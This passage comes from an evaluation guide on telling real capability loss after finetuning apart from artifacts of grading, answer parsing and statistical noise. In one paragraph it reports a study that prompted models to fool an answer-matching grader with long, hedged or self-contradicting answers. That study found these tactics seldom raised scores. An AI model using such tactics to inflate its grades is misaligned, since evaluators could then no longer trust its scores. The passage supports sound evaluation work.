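The 90.0% allows a rough estimate of how much knowledge was missing. Exact match fell by 21 points, so at least 21 in every 100 questions went from right to wrong. If a tenth of those stayed wrong when the prompt included worked examples, the remaining loss would be a few points. The true loss could differ, because the examples might also have helped the original model, and might have made the finetuned model miss questions it had answered correctly without them. A full comparison would give the examples to both models on every question.

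An evaluator who ran only MMLU would have missed that the model no longer gave short answers to short questions, a change users would notice. MMLU also would not have helped the evaluator choose between training methods. Chen and colleagues tried two ways of protecting Llama's general abilities, both using Wikipedia-style text. Training on the text directly lowered TriviaQA exact match further, to 32.87. Keeping the model's next-token probabilities on that text close to the original model's raised it to 51.62. On non-medical MMLU questions, the two methods scored 64.88 and 65.24, against 65.51 for ordinary finetuning.

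An evaluator who ran only exact match would have made the opposite mistake and reported a large loss of knowledge. Qwen2.5 3B is the extreme case. Its exact-match score fell from 30.57 to 1.04, a loss of 97%, which looks like total amnesia. Its F1 score, which gives partial credit for shared words, fell from 39.10 to 13.58, a loss of 65%. F1 combines precision (the share of the answer's words that are in the reference) with recall (the share of the reference's words that are in the answer):

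F1 = 2 × precision × recall/(precision + recall)

If the reference answer is "Oasis", the answer "It was Oasis" has a precision of 1/3 and a recall of 1, so its F1 score is 0.5, while exact match gives it zero. A 30-word explanation that mentions Oasis once has an F1 score of only 0.06. The 3B model's remaining F1 score shows that it still produced some of the right words, but a low score can come from wrong answers or from long correct ones. Finding out how much the model had forgotten requires reading the answers or using a better grader.

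Multiple-choice scores also fell in some cases. TruthfulQA tests common misconceptions, and its MC2 score is the share of probability that a model puts on the true answers in a list of true and false ones. It fell by about 16 points for Qwen2.5 7B and 13 for the 3B model, but by only 1.5 for Llama. Both Qwen models had instruction training before the medical finetuning and the Llama model did not, so the finetuning may have undone some of that training. It may also have changed how much probability the models give to particular wordings, and a score based on probabilities can't separate that from a weaker ability to tell true answers from false ones.

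### Ways to grade an open answer

Exact match takes little compute and almost never accepts a wrong answer, but it can reject many right ones. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (Feng, Zhang and Chen, 2026) compared graders on 384 human-checked answers to factual questions from five systems, including ChatGPT and GPT-4. The table shows the average credit that each grader withheld from right answers and gave to wrong ones.

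| Grader | Credit withheld from right answers | Credit given to wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 82.1% | 1.0% |
| F1 | 66.6% | 6.9% |
| Reference appears anywhere in the answer | 28.4% | 5.8% |
| BEM, a small model trained to spot equivalent answers | 15.3% | 39.5% |
| Language model with the reference, right or wrong only | 19.8% | 2.7% |
| FactForm, a language model with the reference and retrieved evidence | 8.2% | 7.3% |

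Exact match did better in Feng and colleagues' pilot study, where it rejected 42% of the right answers and accepted none of the wrong ones. Its strictness depends on how the tested models write, which finetuning tends to change. Searching for the reference anywhere in the answer is more tolerant, but it also accepts "It wasn't Oasis" when the reference is "Oasis".

Maths answers allow stricter rules without the same drawback. A numeric check compares values instead of text, and a symbolic checker can recognise that x(x + 1) equals x² + x. Benchmark designers sometimes pick questions to suit the checker. According to *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), FrontierMath uses only problems whose answers are numbers or objects that a standard algebra program can represent, which narrows what it can test. The paper instead uses Gemini 2.5 Pro to extract and check the answers, and the results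 are nearly identical to human grading.

Symbolic checkers make mistakes too. *BERT-as-a-Judge* (Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues, 2026) compared the grades that one checker, Math-Verify, gave to answers from 36 models with those of a large language model, which had agreed with human graders on 97.5% of a sample. Even counting only the answers that the software could extract, Math-Verify understated Gemma-3 12B's accuracy on open-ended maths by 8.9 points.

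The natural way to check a program is to run it on test cases, as HumanEval does. This accepts any working solution, however the model writes it, but a program can pass every test and still fail on an input the tests leave out.

For most other short answers, the best general method is answer matching. The tested model sees only the question, and a second model decides whether its answer means the same as a reference answer. Chandak and colleagues told the second model to check only whether the answer contained at least as much information as the reference, not whether it was correct. An answer of "Labrador" would match the reference "dog", but not the reverse. Numbers had to agree within 1%.

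Matching an answer to a reference is much easier than judging its correctness without one. On MATH, the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek V3 agreed with the true grades at π = 0.98 when it had the reference and 0.72 when it didn't. A matcher with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97. On MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, two harder exam-style benchmarks, the better matchers agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human did. When strong judges had no reference, more than 80% of their errors were accepting wrong answers. Such a judge could hide a capability loss if the finetuned model still writes fluent, plausible answers.

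Graders that see a reference look much worse in Feng and colleagues' results than in Chandak and colleagues', but the two studies used different standards. Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific right answer, and their human graders compared each response with the reference. Feng and colleagues' human graders looked up the facts themselves and found that about 30% of the answers the dataset marks as wrong were right. These errors often arose because the reference list was incomplete. Even a matcher that compares answers with the reference very accurately will mark a right answer wrong if the reference omits it. This matters most when finetuning changes which of several right answers the model tends to give.

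In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a language-model grader agreed with humans on 88.3% of the answers. Nearly all its errors came from grading too strictly. It rejected 15% of the answers that humans accepted, sometimes because a correct answer was less specific than the reference.

In *Gaming the Answer Matcher*, Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could trick a matcher, which Chandak and colleagues had not done. They prompted models to write long answers, to give vague answers with several possibilities when unsure, or to put the right answer first and contradict it later. None of these tactics generally raised scores, and they often lowered them. This is reassuring about cheating, but the lower scores complicate measuring capability loss. If finetuning makes a model wordier, its score may fall either because the matcher marks down long answers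 or because the answers are worse. Scores also depend on the choice of matcher. The small Gemma-2-2B gave far higher scores than the other matchers on GPQA Diamond and sometimes marked every answer in a subset as right.

### When the grader treats the two models differently

A grader that has the same error rates on both models makes a real drop look smaller but doesn't create a false one. If it accepts 95% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones, a true drop of 10 points will show up as 9. The comparison becomes unreliable if finetuning changes how often the grader is wrong.

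Suppose that a model answers 70% of the questions correctly both before and after finetuning, but its answers become longer. The grader accepts 95% of the right answers before and only 80% after, and it accepts 5% of the wrong ones both times. The measured scores are:

- before: 0.70 × 0.95 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 68.0%
- after: 0.70 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.05 = 57.5%

The test shows a drop of 10.5 points when the model has lost no capability. A larger benchmark would not correct this error and would make the wrong result look more certain.

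Differences of this size occur between real models. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues used a word-overlap rule to grade answers to questions about a given passage. Excluding failures to extract an answer, the rule understated the accuracy of Gemma-3 1B by 12.2 points and that of Gemma-3 4B by 30.8, often because the answers were too wordy. Language-model graders are also less reliable on such answers. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) used three language models to grade six chatbots' answers to 150 news questions. The graders disagreed mostly over paraphrased answers in Russian and French and over answers that surrounded the main fact with a longer explanation.

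Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows that a grader can reverse the ranking of two models. On biology questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but two language-model judges scored it 12.7 and 11.5 points lower. Both judges were much worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones when grading Gemma. The original and finetuned versions of a model should usually be more alike than these two models, so the distortion should be smaller. But it won't always be negligible, because finetuning can change answers substantially. The legal finetuning that Thede and colleagues studied shortened answers by more than a third in two model families.

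Evaluators can correct for this if people grade a sample of the answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives the method, which needs the share of right answers that the grader accepts (a) and the share of wrong answers that it rejects (r):

true accuracy = (measured accuracy + r − 1)/(a + r − 1)

For the finetuned model in the example, this gives (0.575 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.95 − 1) = 70%, which is correct. Using the original model's acceptance rate of 0.95 in place of 0.80 gives 58.3%, which increases the false drop from 10.5 points to 11.7. In Fiedler's biology comparison, applying one correction to both models put Gemma behind by 33.0 points in one case and 21.8 in the other. A method that used labelled answers from each model correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13 to 15 points instead of 4.8.

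The sample should therefore include answers from both models, and the people grading them shouldn't know which model wrote each answer. It also needs to be fairly large. With 200 correct answers from one model, an acceptance rate of 80% has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so the correction can't show whether a two-point drop is real. When the correction is large or uncertain, it is better to change the grader or ask both models for short answers.

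### Open-ended tests have a floor too

Models can rarely guess the answers to open-ended questions, but a low starting score still limits how far they can fall. Qwen2.5 3B answered 2.97% of PopQA correctly before finetuning and 1.45% after, a loss of about half its score but only 1.5 points. On a 200-question test, that would be a drop from about six right answers to three. The 7B model could lose at most 5.51 points, so its small drop to 4.95% is weaker evidence of stability than it appears next to Llama's drop from 19.30% to 11.60%.

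Strict grading can create the same problem on easier questions. If exact match rejects most of the original model's right answers, the model's score before finetuning will be low and have little room to fall. Grading a few dozen of the original model's answers by hand before finetuning will show whether the questions are too hard or the grader is too strict.

### Which format suits which loss

| Suspected loss | Questions to use | Grading |
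|---|---|---|
| Factual knowledge | The same facts as short answers and as multiple choice | Answer matching for the short answers |
| Recall without hints | Short answers, with and without reasoning first | Answer matching |
| Long calculations | Open-ended problems with many steps | Numeric or symbolic check, with a matcher for the answers it rejects |
| Programming | Tasks that require working code | Running the code on tests |
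| Choosing from a given list | Multiple choice with shuffled options | Comparing letters |
| Giving short answers in a fixed form | Short answers with the form stated in the prompt | Exact match, reported separately from correctness |
| Summaries and translations | The task itself | People, or a language model with a detailed marking scheme |

Testing factual knowledge in both formats is worth the extra work because they fail in different ways. If short-answer scores fall and multiple-choice scores don't, the model probably still has much of the knowledge, and the next step is to read the failed answers and try a prompt with worked examples. But multiple-choice scores can also hold steady because the options give the answer away, so they need to be compared with scores from a run with the questions hidden. If only multiple-choice scores fall, the model may have started favoring certain letters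 or stopped following the answer format. A fall in both is better evidence of lost knowledge, especially if it occurs on the same questions.

Evaluators can often make the short-answer version by removing the options from an existing benchmark, but many questions, such as "Which of the following is correct?", don't work without them. When Chandak and colleagues kept only questions with one specific answer, they lost more than half, and the rest leaned towards science and engineering. In MMLU-Pro, the number of law, psychology and history questions fell sharply. Someone checking whether finetuning damaged a model's legal knowledge would probably have to write new questions.

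## How much of a drop comes from answers that could not be read?

A model can write the correct answer and still get no credit because the scoring program doesn't find it. If finetuning changes how often this happens, the score will change even if the model's ability doesn't.

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), Chen, Zaharia and Zou gave the same 50 easy programming problems to the March and June versions of GPT-4. The share of answers that passed exactly as written fell from 52% to 10%, which many readers took as proof that GPT-4 was getting worse. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in *Is GPT-4 Getting Worse over Time?* (2023) that the June version had started putting formatting marks around its code. The code failed to run because the test submitted the whole output. When Chen, Zaharia and Zou later removed the extra text, many more of the June programs passed. They had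 also reported a large drop in accuracy on questions about prime numbers, which occurred because every number in the test was prime and the June version nearly always answered no.

### Why a program finds no answer

Suppose the prompt tells a model to finish with "Final answer:" and a number, and the scoring program searches for that phrase. The question is again how many boxes of eggs the café needs, and the right answer is 15.

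| Cause | Example of an output | What might recover the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Missing marker | "So the café needs 15 boxes." | A more tolerant rule |
| Changed format | The number 15 inside a code block | A more tolerant rule |
| Truncation | "That makes 180 eggs, and 180 / 12 =" | A new run with a higher limit |
| Repetition | "The café uses 30 eggs a day" again and again | A new run, but often nothing |
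| Refusal | "I can't help with that." | Nothing, since the model gave no answer |
| Conflicting answers | "Final answer: 15. Final answer: 16." | A rule chosen in advance |

Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues told all 36 of their models to finish with this phrase. On open-ended maths, Llama-3 70B failed to do so in a readable form more than 60% of the time, and Qwen-3 32B about 20%. These failures lowered Llama-3 70B's measured accuracy by 29 points. They lowered the much smaller Llama-3 8B's by less than one point, so a more capable model's answers aren't always easier to parse. On multiple-choice questions, parsing failures lowered Llama-3 70B's accuracy by only about one point, so a good parse rate on one benchmark doesn't guarantee a good one on another.

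Sometimes the prompt causes unreadable answers. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) ran ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks to look for scoring faults. One benchmark, CyberMetric, shows models the required answer format with a placeholder where the answer should go. Two models returned mostly empty outputs, one copied the placeholder, and one continued the instructions instead of answering. All four gave valid answers after the researchers removed the placeholder.

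Generation settings can also prevent a model from giving its answer. RedSage-Bench, another of the eight, stops a model at its first line break. Qwen3.6 produces a line break while it is still reasoning, so its outputs were empty. Letting it finish and removing the reasoning before extraction raised its score by 85.9 points. SecEval allows five tokens per answer, but the service hosting GPT-5.4 rejects any limit below 16. Every request failed, and the scoring program searched the error messages for answer letters. A few matched the correct answers by chance, which gave GPT-5.4 a score of 0.3%. With a limit of 16 tokens, it scored 81.4%.

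Training a model to reason can make its answers many times longer. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) tested 53 models on simple arithmetic tasks. Phi-4 used 379 tokens per answer on average, while Phi-4-reasoning, a version trained to reason before answering, used 6,066. In one comparison, limiting reasoning models to 1,024 tokens lowered accuracy from 72% to 44%. The paper calls this a collapse, and it would be one for a user with the same limit, but outputs cut off in the middle of reasoning are weak evidence of how well the models can do arithmetic.

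Some models produce no visible text. *CAVEWOMAN* (Adeyemi, Rossi and Dernoncourt, 2026) studied what happens when users shorten their questions or ask for terse answers. When asked for terse answers, Kimi-K2.6 used its whole token allowance on hidden reasoning and returned nothing for at least 99% of the questions, so the paper's averages exclude it. Missing answers probably explain some of the paper's lowest scores too. In a setting that cut each question to at most 15 tokens and each answer to about 20, GPT-4o's score on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, fell from 81.5% to 0.0%. Random guessing would score about 50%, so most of these outputs can't have contained a readable yes or no.

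Models that repeat themselves are often cut off at the token limit. In *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025) finetuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on multiple-choice questions from the American bar exam. Before finetuning, both models often repeated a sentence until they reached the limit. The scoring program could still read the answer letter if the prompt asked for it first, but if the prompt asked for the explanation first, the model never got to the letter. Finetuning on even one example per area of law taught the models to stop.

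Truncation can also remove only part of an answer. In *Fine-Grained Japanese Clinical Named Entity Recognition*, Han, Yagahara and colleagues (2026) finetuned nine language models to list the medical terms in sentences from case reports. If a list was cut off, their program kept the complete entries, so the output still parsed but lacked the later terms. Raising the output limit from 900 tokens to 2,600 or 4,096 for the same finetuned models increased F1, calculated here over terms instead of words, by 0.052 to 0.085. They also tested two older systems that label the text directly and so can't run out of output tokens. At the higher limit, the eight bigger language models beat the better of these systems by 0.041 to 0.073, which is about as large as the gain from raising the limit. The share of outputs that reached the limit would have revealed the truncation, but a high parse rate would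 not.

### Dividing a drop into two parts

If the program counts unparsed outputs as wrong, the score is the product of two numbers:

accuracy = parse rate × accuracy among parsed outputs

Suppose the program can read 98% of a model's outputs before finetuning, and 80% of those are right. The score is 78.4%. After finetuning, the program can read only 70% of the outputs, and 79% of those are right, which gives 55.3%. To divide the drop of 23.1 points, change one of the two numbers and hold the other at its average:

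- from parsing: (98% − 70%) × 79.5% = 22.3 points
- from accuracy among parsed outputs: (80% − 79%) × 84% = 0.8 points

Using averages avoids having to choose whether the parse rate or accuracy changes first. Parsing would account for 22.4 points of the drop if we used the old accuracy, and 22.1 if we used the new one.

The model has lost only about one point of ability if the unparsed outputs contain right answers as often as the parsed ones. The program can't check this, because it couldn't read the answers in 30% of the after model's outputs. If those answers are all wrong, the after model's true score is 55.3%, and if they are all right, it is 85.3%. The before model's true score is between 78.4% and 80.4%. The true change therefore lies between a loss of 25.1 points and a gain of 6.9, so an evaluator can't tell whether the model got better or worse. For the score to have stayed the same,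 between 77% and 84% of the after model's unparsed outputs would have to be right, depending on how many of the before model's were.

Counting unreadable answers as all wrong or all right can give a badly mistaken score. Llama-3 70B lost 29 points because the program couldn't read 60% or more of its maths outputs, so somewhat fewer than half of those outputs contained right answers.

The before model answered the same questions, so its accuracy on the ones that are now unparsed also helps show how hard they are. Suppose the before model got 80% right overall. If it also got about 80% right on the unparsed questions, they are of ordinary difficulty. If it got only 50% of them right, the program is mostly failing to read answers to hard questions, and the after model would probably have missed many of those anyway.

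### When finetuning makes answers easier to read

In the bar-exam study, finetuning made answers much easier to read. The program found no answer letter in 42.72% of Llama 2's outputs and 30.47% of Llama 3's before finetuning. After training on 20 questions from each of seven areas of law, both figures were below 3%. Fernandes and colleagues counted the unparsed outputs as wrong, so their averages allow the same division:

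| | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Parse rate | 57.3% → 97.5% | 69.5% → 98.4% |
| Accuracy | 18.5% → 34.1% | 35.8% → 52.5% |
| Accuracy among parsed outputs | 32.3% → 35.0% | 51.5% → 53.4% |
| Gain from parsing | 13.5 points | 15.1 points |
| Gain from accuracy among parsed outputs | 2.1 points | 1.6 points |

About nine tenths of each gain came from parsing. Fernandes and colleagues conclude that the models also got better at answering the exam, but these averages are weak evidence for that.

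Their results for individual prompts support the same conclusion. They tried many combinations of answer format, worked examples and order of explanation and answer. Before finetuning, half of the Llama 3 runs had 6% or fewer unparsed outputs, but the worst run had 100%, which raised the average. With its best combination, Llama 3 did about as well before finetuning (56.9%) as after training on 20 questions per area (59.0%) or on the full set (55.7%). Differences this small could easily be due to chance on a 200-question exam.

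A higher parse rate can hide a real loss in capability. Suppose finetuning had lowered Llama 3's accuracy among parsed outputs by three points, from 51.5% to 48.5%, while improving the parse rate as it actually did. The measured score would still have risen by 12 points, from 35.8% to 47.7%, and an evaluator relying on that score would have missed the loss.

Changes in parse rate can also affect scores without any finetuning. Adeyemi and colleagues first asked Gemma-4-E4B to reason in full sentences, then asked it to leave out words such as "the" and "of". Its score on the science and maths questions in MMLU rose from 36.5% to 71.9%, but its parse rate also rose, from 49% to 88%. The higher parse rate accounts for about 30 of the 35 points, so they don't count the increase as an improvement in reasoning. The full-sentence answers may have reached the 400-token limit more often, but they did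 not separate truncation from other parsing failures.

### Count them as wrong, drop them or extract them again?

How an evaluator treats unparsed outputs can change a score greatly, as an audit by Berriche and colleagues shows. One task in CTI-Bench asks models to identify the type of weakness behind a security flaw, and its official scorer ignores unparsed outputs. Gemma-4 gave two readable answers to 1,000 questions, and both were right, so its official score was 100.0%. Counting the other 998 as wrong gives 0.2%. When Gemma-4 was run again with a standardised prompt and a language model extracted the answers, it scored 70.9%, which is probably much closer to what it can do.

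**Counting unparsed outputs as wrong** gives the lowest score consistent with the data. This is a sensible way to measure usefulness when another program has to read the answer, because that program would fail too. It also doesn't reward a model for refusing difficult questions. But it underestimates ability whenever an unparsed output contains a right answer, so a change of format can look like a loss of ability.

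**Dropping unparsed outputs** means assuming that they would have been right as often as the rest. This is often false, because hard questions tend to need longer answers, which are more likely to hit the length limit. Suppose a test has 700 easy and 300 hard questions. Before finetuning, the program can read every output, and the model gets 90% of the easy questions and 50% of the hard ones right, or 78% overall. Finetuning makes the model's answers longer, and 200 of its answers to hard questions no longer fit within the limit. The table shows what an evaluator would see if the model lost no ability, and what they would see if its accuracy fell by seven percentage points on both kinds of question.

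| Policy | Before | After, no loss | After, seven-point loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 78% | 78% | 71% |
| Count unparsed as wrong | 78% | 68% | 62% |
| Drop unparsed | 78% | 85% | 78% |
| Use only the 800 questions parsed both times | 85% | 85% | 78% |

If the evaluator drops the unparsed outputs, a model that has lost nothing appears to gain seven points, and a model that has lost seven points appears unchanged. If the evaluator counts them as wrong, the first model appears to lose ten points, and the second model's loss appears more than twice as large as it is.

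Restricting both scores to questions parsed both times gives the right change here, because both models are then scored on the same mix of easy and hard questions. But the result applies only to those 800 questions. If the model lost most of its ability on the hardest questions, this comparison would miss much of the loss. It can also mislead if the finetuned model runs out of tokens mainly on questions it is getting wrong, because this excludes its failures but keeps similar questions it answered correctly.

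Dropping unparsed answers can also make the score too low. A model might answer easy questions in a casual sentence and use the required format only for hard ones. The score would then cover only the harder part of the test.

**Extracting again with a more tolerant method** is usually best if the outputs contain answers. Srivastava and colleagues' program looks for a number in the required box, then for phrases such as "The answer is", then in code blocks and other formatting, and then applies rules specific to each task. They developed it by examining more than 5,000 responses and report that it succeeds 98.7% of the time. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a small model to compare the whole output with the reference answer, without a separate extraction step. On MATH, a set of competition problems, it agreed with a much larger model on 93.7% of the answers, compared with 73.3%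 for a pattern-matching program. The small model takes about a fifth of a second per answer on a laptop processor.

A loose extraction rule can also bias the score, because it can find answers the model never gave. On a four-option test, a rule that picks up a stray letter will be right about a quarter of the time by luck. If 30% of the outputs contain no answer, that adds about 7.5 points to the score. A language model used as an extractor can work out the answer itself if it is given the question, so it should be given only the output, with instructions that allow it to report that there is no answer. The evaluator should also apply the new method to every output from both models, including those the first program could read, because a rule written to fit one model's failures will tend to favour that model.

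Re-extraction can't recover a letter that the model never wrote. Fernandes and colleagues had already tried a second, deliberately permissive set of patterns on every failure so that the original models wouldn't be at a disadvantage, and those models still had high failure rates. For truncated outputs, the remedy is to run both models again with a higher output limit. Refusals need a separate count, because a model that declines a question may or may not know the answer.

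### Parsed outputs can be misread

The parse rate measures how often the program finds something, which may not be the model's answer. SECURE, another benchmark in the cybersecurity audit, takes the first answer letter it finds. Primus-Merged, a model specialised in cybersecurity, responded with free-form explanations, and the program took letters from the middle of them. The model scored 48 points below comparable models. GPT-5.4's 0.3% on SecEval also came from text in error messages that the program counted as answers.

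Two reasonable parsing rules can also extract different answers from the same output. In a CTI-Bench task on the severity of security flaws, one rule reads the last line, where the model is told to put its answer. The other, used by the official program, takes the last answer-like string anywhere in the output. The two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the outputs in which at least one of them found an answer. Both rules could have high parse rates and still give different scores.

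Even a correctly extracted answer can be marked wrong when it is compared with the answer key. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that pattern matching understated Qwen-3 32B's accuracy on multiple-choice questions by 23.8 points. Parsing failures accounted for only half a point, and the rest came from the comparison step. An evaluator who checked only the parse rate would have missed nearly all of the error.

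In the study of terse answers, Qwen3.5-9B scored 19.9% on an easy four-option science test, below the 25% expected by chance, even with no restriction on its style. Adeyemi and colleagues say that the parse rate doesn't explain this. The scoring program might be extracting the wrong letter from the answers, but confirming that would require checking the outputs.

### How high does the parse rate need to be?

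Adeyemi and colleagues report that terse language improved a score only if the program could read at least 95% of the outputs in the unrestricted setting. Of their 80 combinations of model, benchmark and type of restriction, 45 fell below that threshold. The worst was Claude Sonnet 4.6 on CommonsenseQA, a five-option test, where the program could read 3.7% of the outputs and the score was 1.0%. Removing small words from the questions appeared to raise the score to 6.0%.

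The rule prevented several false claims, but the figure of 95% is a convention. The size of drop that the evaluator wants to detect gives a better threshold. Suppose unparsed outputs count as wrong and the measured drop is d. Reading the after model's unparsed outputs could raise its score by at most their share of the test, u(after). Reading the before model's could raise its score by at most u(before). The true drop therefore lies within these limits:

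d − u(after) ≤ true drop ≤ d + u(before)

If a measured drop is larger than the finetuned model's share of unparsed answers, unreadable answers can't explain all of it. With 5% unparsed after finetuning, a 12-point drop must include at least 7 points of real decline on the test, while a 3-point drop might include none. Unparsed answers from the original model can hide a real decline. If 5% of its answers were unparsed and the measured score stays flat after finetuning, up to 5 points of loss could be hidden.

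An evaluator can be certain of detecting a true drop only if the two models' unparsed shares add up to less than that drop. Parse rates of 99% for both models leave two points of uncertainty, which is small enough to detect a three-point drop, but rates of 95% leave ten. Even Srivastava and colleagues' extractor, with a success rate of 98.7%, would leave 2.6 points if it performed equally well on both models. Random variation adds further uncertainty that needs a separate allowance.

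Requiring a 95% parse rate is therefore too lenient for small score changes and stricter than necessary for large ones. GPT-4o's 4.1-point gain on GSM8K passed Adeyemi and colleagues' rule, although at a parse rate of exactly 95%, better parsing alone could raise a score by up to five points. If a score falls by 40 points and 10% of the outputs after finetuning are unparsed, at least 30 points of the drop must have another cause.

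Their rule also applies only to gains, so it checks the parse rate of the setting with the lower score. For a drop, the equivalent check is on the finetuned model, because finetuning may have made its answers harder to parse. Checking only the original model's parse rate does not rule out this problem, which is the most common false alarm.

These limits assume the worst about every unparsed output, which is too cautious if someone can read some of them. Suppose the finetuned model leaves 300 of 1,000 outputs unparsed, and a person reads 100 of them, chosen at random. If 77 contain right answers, the share of right answers among all 300 is probably within about eight points of 77%. This narrows the range for the overall score from 30 points wide to about 5.

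### What to log and what to read

Berriche and colleagues recommend storing the raw outputs, because an evaluator can then change the extraction rule and score them again without rerunning the model. For each question and each model, the log should contain:

- the exact prompt, including the chat template, and the generation settings
- the full output, including any reasoning that the program removes before scoring
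- the number of tokens and the reason the output ended, such as a normal finish, the length limit, a stop sequence or an error
- the extracted answer and the rule that found it
- the result, recorded as right, wrong or unparsed

The log should include generation settings because they can change the format as well as the answer. The CyberMetric paper specifies random sampling, while the released software always takes the most probable token. Switching between them changed Primus-Merged's score on the benchmark by 40 points, largely because it changed how often the model followed the answer format.

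Recording unparsed outputs separately also improves the question-by-question comparison. The usual table counts a question that goes from right to unparsed as a loss flip, but this is much weaker evidence of lost ability than a change from right to wrong. If most loss flips are from right to unparsed, the evaluator should fix the answer extraction before interpreting the drop.

The reason each output ended shows what to fix first. If many outputs reached the length limit, both models need a new run with a higher limit. If the outputs finished normally but the program found no answer in them, a more tolerant rule for extracting answers may be enough. Empty outputs and error messages usually indicate a software problem.

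After these repairs, someone should read the remaining unparsed outputs, or a random sample of about 100 from each model if there are too many. The reader should again not know which model wrote each output, and should note whether it contains a right answer, a wrong answer, a refusal or no answer. The most informative outputs to read next are the finetuned model's answers that the program parsed but marked wrong, on questions the model got right before finetuning. Reading even 30 of them will usually reveal any systematic parsing error. A few outputs that the program marked right are worth checking too, since a tolerant rule can give credit for a letter the model mentioned only in passing.

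## Is the drop larger than the noise?

Even when a program reads every answer correctly, a score can fall by luck. In the invented 100-question test with 12 loss flips and eight gain flips, the model scored 70% before finetuning and 66% after. The usual formula for comparing two scores assumes that they come from different questions, and it gives a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30/100 + 0.66 × 0.34/100), or 6.6 points. Both models answered the same questions, which reduces the standard error to 4.5 points. A four-point drop could easily be luck with either standard error, but on a larger test the choice of formula can decide whether an evaluator notices a real loss.

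### Why the two scores are not independent

Some of the luck in a score comes from the choice of questions. A benchmark that happens to contain easy questions raises both models' scores, so most of this luck cancels out when an evaluator subtracts one score from the other. The usual formula for the standard error of the difference counts this luck twice because it treats the two scores as independent.

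A paired comparison looks at the change on each question. Count each loss flip as 1, each gain flip as −1 and each unchanged question as 0. With b loss flips, c gain flips and N questions, the average is (b − c)/N, which is the drop in the score. Its standard error is:

√[(flip rate − drop²)/N]

The flip rate is (b + c)/N. The flip rate and the drop are both expressed as fractions, such as 0.20 and 0.04. If finetuning doesn't change the model's true accuracy, the formula simplifies to about √(flip rate/N).

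*When LLMs Get Significantly Worse* (Kübler, Budhathoki and colleagues, 2026) compares the usual and paired formulas for a model with 50% accuracy and a flip rate of 10%. The usual formula, which treats the scores as independent, gives a variance (the square of the standard error) of 0.5/N, while the paired formula gives 0.1/N. The usual formula therefore overstates the standard error by a factor of √5, or about 2.2. On 1,000 questions, the standard error is 2.2 points with the usual formula and 1.0 with the paired one, so a three-point drop that is convincing in the paired analysis would look unremarkable in the usual one.

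Pairing reduces the standard error less when the two models disagree more. Wang (2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of models in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* and found that the paired standard error of their difference was usually about the same as the ordinary standard error of one model's score, √(accuracy × (1 − accuracy)/N). A model and its finetuned version should normally be more alike than two models from different developers, so this rule gives a cautious estimate when a paper reports only averages. The FORM study measured a 2.6-point drop on 9,183 MMLU questions. The rule gives a standard error of 0.44 points for that drop, and the unpaired formula gives 0.64. The drop is at least four standard errors by either method, so chance in the choice of questions can't explain it. On HumanEval, which has 164 questions, Wang calculates that two typical models with about 50%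 accuracy must differ by 8 points to pass the usual threshold for significance, or 11 without pairing.

### Treating flips as coin tosses

The statistician Quinn McNemar published a test for paired results in 1947, and Kübler and colleagues adapt it to ask whether a model got worse. If the model's true accuracy hasn't changed, a flip is as likely to be a loss as a gain, like a toss of a fair coin. The exact one-sided version of the test has three steps:

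1. Count the loss flips (b) and the gain flips (c).
2. Ignore the questions on which the score didn't change.
3. Calculate the probability that b + c tosses of a fair coin would come up heads b times or more.

This probability is the p-value. Researchers conventionally call a drop statistically significant if its p-value is below 5%.

Suppose that after finetuning, a model gets seven questions wrong that it used to get right, and one right that it used to get wrong, on a 100-question test. If losses and gains were equally likely, these eight changes would be like eight coin tosses, which have 2⁸ = 256 equally likely sequences. Eight of those sequences contain exactly seven heads and one contains eight, so the p-value is 9/256, or 3.5%. Thirteen losses and seven gains would produce the same six-point drop, but the p-value would be 13%, because the gap between heads and tails varies more over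 20 tosses than over eight.

With 12 losses and eight gains, the p-value is 25%. With four losses and no gains, it is 6.25%, so the test can't reach the 5% threshold with fewer than five flips.

A p-value of 3.5% means that a model with unchanged accuracy would produce a result at least this bad 3.5% of the time. It is not the probability that the model is undamaged. The one-sided test detects only losses, so the evaluator has to choose it before seeing the scores. A two-sided test, which detects changes in either direction, doubles the p-value here to 7.0%. McNemar's original formula, (b − c)²/(b + c), approximates the two-sided result well when there are many flips, but with seven losses and one gain it gives a p-value of 3.4%, about half the exact value.

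A low p-value does not identify the cause of a drop. Kübler and colleagues tested OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20B twice with the same parameters, once with room for 128,000 tokens and once with room for 32,000. Its score on a set of science and maths questions fell from 65.6% to 58.6%, with a p-value of 0.00001, the lowest their method could produce. If finetuning makes answers too long or hard to read, the test will also show a significant drop.

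### How much do scores change when nothing should?

Kübler and colleagues at Amazon tested whether compressing a model makes it worse. Their main compression method was quantisation, which stores the model's numbers with fewer bits. They ran Llama 3.1 8B and several other models on six benchmarks with 25,282 questions in total, always with greedy decoding.

The first four changes to how Llama 3.1 8B was run should have had no effect: running the same command again, using different software to run the model, using one processor instead of eight, and switching to an older type of processor. These changes flipped between 1.3% and 2.8% of the scores because computers round the result of each addition. Adding the same numbers in a different order can therefore give a slightly different sum, which occasionally changes the next token. Of the 331 flips in the simple rerun, 328 were on competition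 maths problems, where the model writes long solutions and one changed token can alter everything after it.

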